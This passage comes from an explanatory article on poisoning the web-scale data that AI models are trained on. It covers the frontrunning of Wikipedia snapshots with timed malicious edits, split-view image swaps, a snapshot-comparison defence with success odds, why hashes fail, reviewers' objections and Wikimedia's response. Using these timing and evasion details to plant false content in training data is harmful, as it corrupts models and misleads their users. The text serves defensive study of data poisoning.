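A developer who does not want to process edit histories can instead compare two snapshots, such as June's and July's, and remove from the June text any sentence that is missing from July's. This would remove the sentence about the green door if an editor had reverted it before the July snapshot.

To get past this check, an edit must either last a month or be live at both copying times. If two well-timed edits each have an independent 6.5% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.065², or about 0.4%. The real chance might be lower, because editors who removed the sentence once may be watching for it. But this calculation doesn't apply to rarely edited pages, where one edit may stay in place for both copies.

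Keeping only the sentences that appear in two snapshots taken a month apart is similar to revision-history filtering with a waiting period of about a month. It needs only two ordinary downloads, but it cannot distinguish a revert from normal editing. If someone rewrites a good sentence between the snapshots, neither version appears in both, so the developer loses the sentence. A looser match would keep more good text, but might also keep a false sentence after an editor had corrected its one wrong word. The resulting corpus is also about a month behind the newest snapshot.

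For the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This check would work poorly for Wikipedia articles, since many other sites copy them and may have copied the bad revision too.

Snapshot comparison does not seem to have been part of any published poisoning experiment.

### Why cryptographic hashes do not help

Cryptographic hashes, which act as file fingerprints, expose a split-view swap because the dataset's makers calculate them before the attacker changes the picture. In frontrunning poisoning, the false sentence is already in the snapshot when Wikimedia calculates the hash, so the poisoned download still matches.

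Even for images, checking hashes can discard usable data. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

### The reviewers' objection

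Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the 2023 study but recorded two concerns, which appear in the final version with a reply. They objected that the attack works only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent" and therefore does not reveal a fundamental flaw in established security methods.

Carlini and colleagues reply that such measures are missing from every large dataset of the past decade, including three released after the study first appeared. They compare this to well-known software bugs that have perfect fixes but remain dangerous because programmers do not always use them. They add that dataset makers have a good reason to avoid hashes, since checking them would shrink the 2018 image dataset to a third of its size.

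The reviewers' objection concerns split-view poisoning. It does not apply to Wikipedia snapshots, because a snapshot that passes every integrity check would still contain any malicious edit it captured. Carlini and colleagues accepted the reviewers' description of the attack and defended its importance with examples from image datasets, though they could have answered that frontrunning works even when hashes are in place.

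The reviewers' other concern is more relevant to Wikipedia. They wanted more discussion of defences, such as ways to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones, and of whether poisoning would still be feasible at scale. The published reply does not address this. The study's proposal to hold snapshots depends on trusted editors, but the study does not specify who counts as one.

### Wikimedia's response

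Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia's researchers about the two proposed defences. The researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study was published. Six of the image datasets in the study have since added hashes, but the study doesn't mention any change to Wikipedia's snapshots, only that Wikimedia was notified.

There seems to be no public record of Wikimedia randomising or delaying its snapshots, or making any other change to them because of the study. It may have made changes without announcing them, as organisations sometimes do with security problems. Wikimedia made the known changes for other reasons. For instance, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement a new pipeline and table with reconciled historical revision data* describes an internal table, updated daily, of all revisions with their times and checksums. Engineers built it to produce statistics about editors.

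The same table could support a defence because it has most of the information needed to spot reverts made soon after a snapshot's cut-off. Wikimedia would still have to decide how long to wait and whose reverts to trust, questions its researchers raised about the Okapi proposal in 2020.
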